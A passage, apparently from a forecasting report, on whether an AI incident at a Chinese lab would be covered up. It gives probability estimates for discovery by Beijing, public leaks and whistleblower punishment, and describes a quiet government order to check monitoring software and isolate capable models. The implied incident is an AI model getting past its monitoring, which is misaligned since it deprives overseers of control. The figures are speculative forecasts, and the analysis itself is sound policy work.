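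The laboratory forecasts are the least certain, because a successful cover-up would leave no precedent to study. A company would have reason to fear regulators, investors and competitors, and the reporting rules might not apply. Beijing would have perhaps an even chance of finding out about an incident within a month, since there would be a few dozen witnesses and only a handful of leading developers to watch. The public would have a 25% chance of learning about it from a leak within a year. An employee who spoke out would probably face punishment (70%).

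If Beijing did find out, it could act forcefully without telling the public, as it did in mid-January 2020. The leadership could order the main AI developers to check their monitoring software and isolate their most capable models. Smaller companies and university researchers might never hear the warning and could keep running models with the same weakness.
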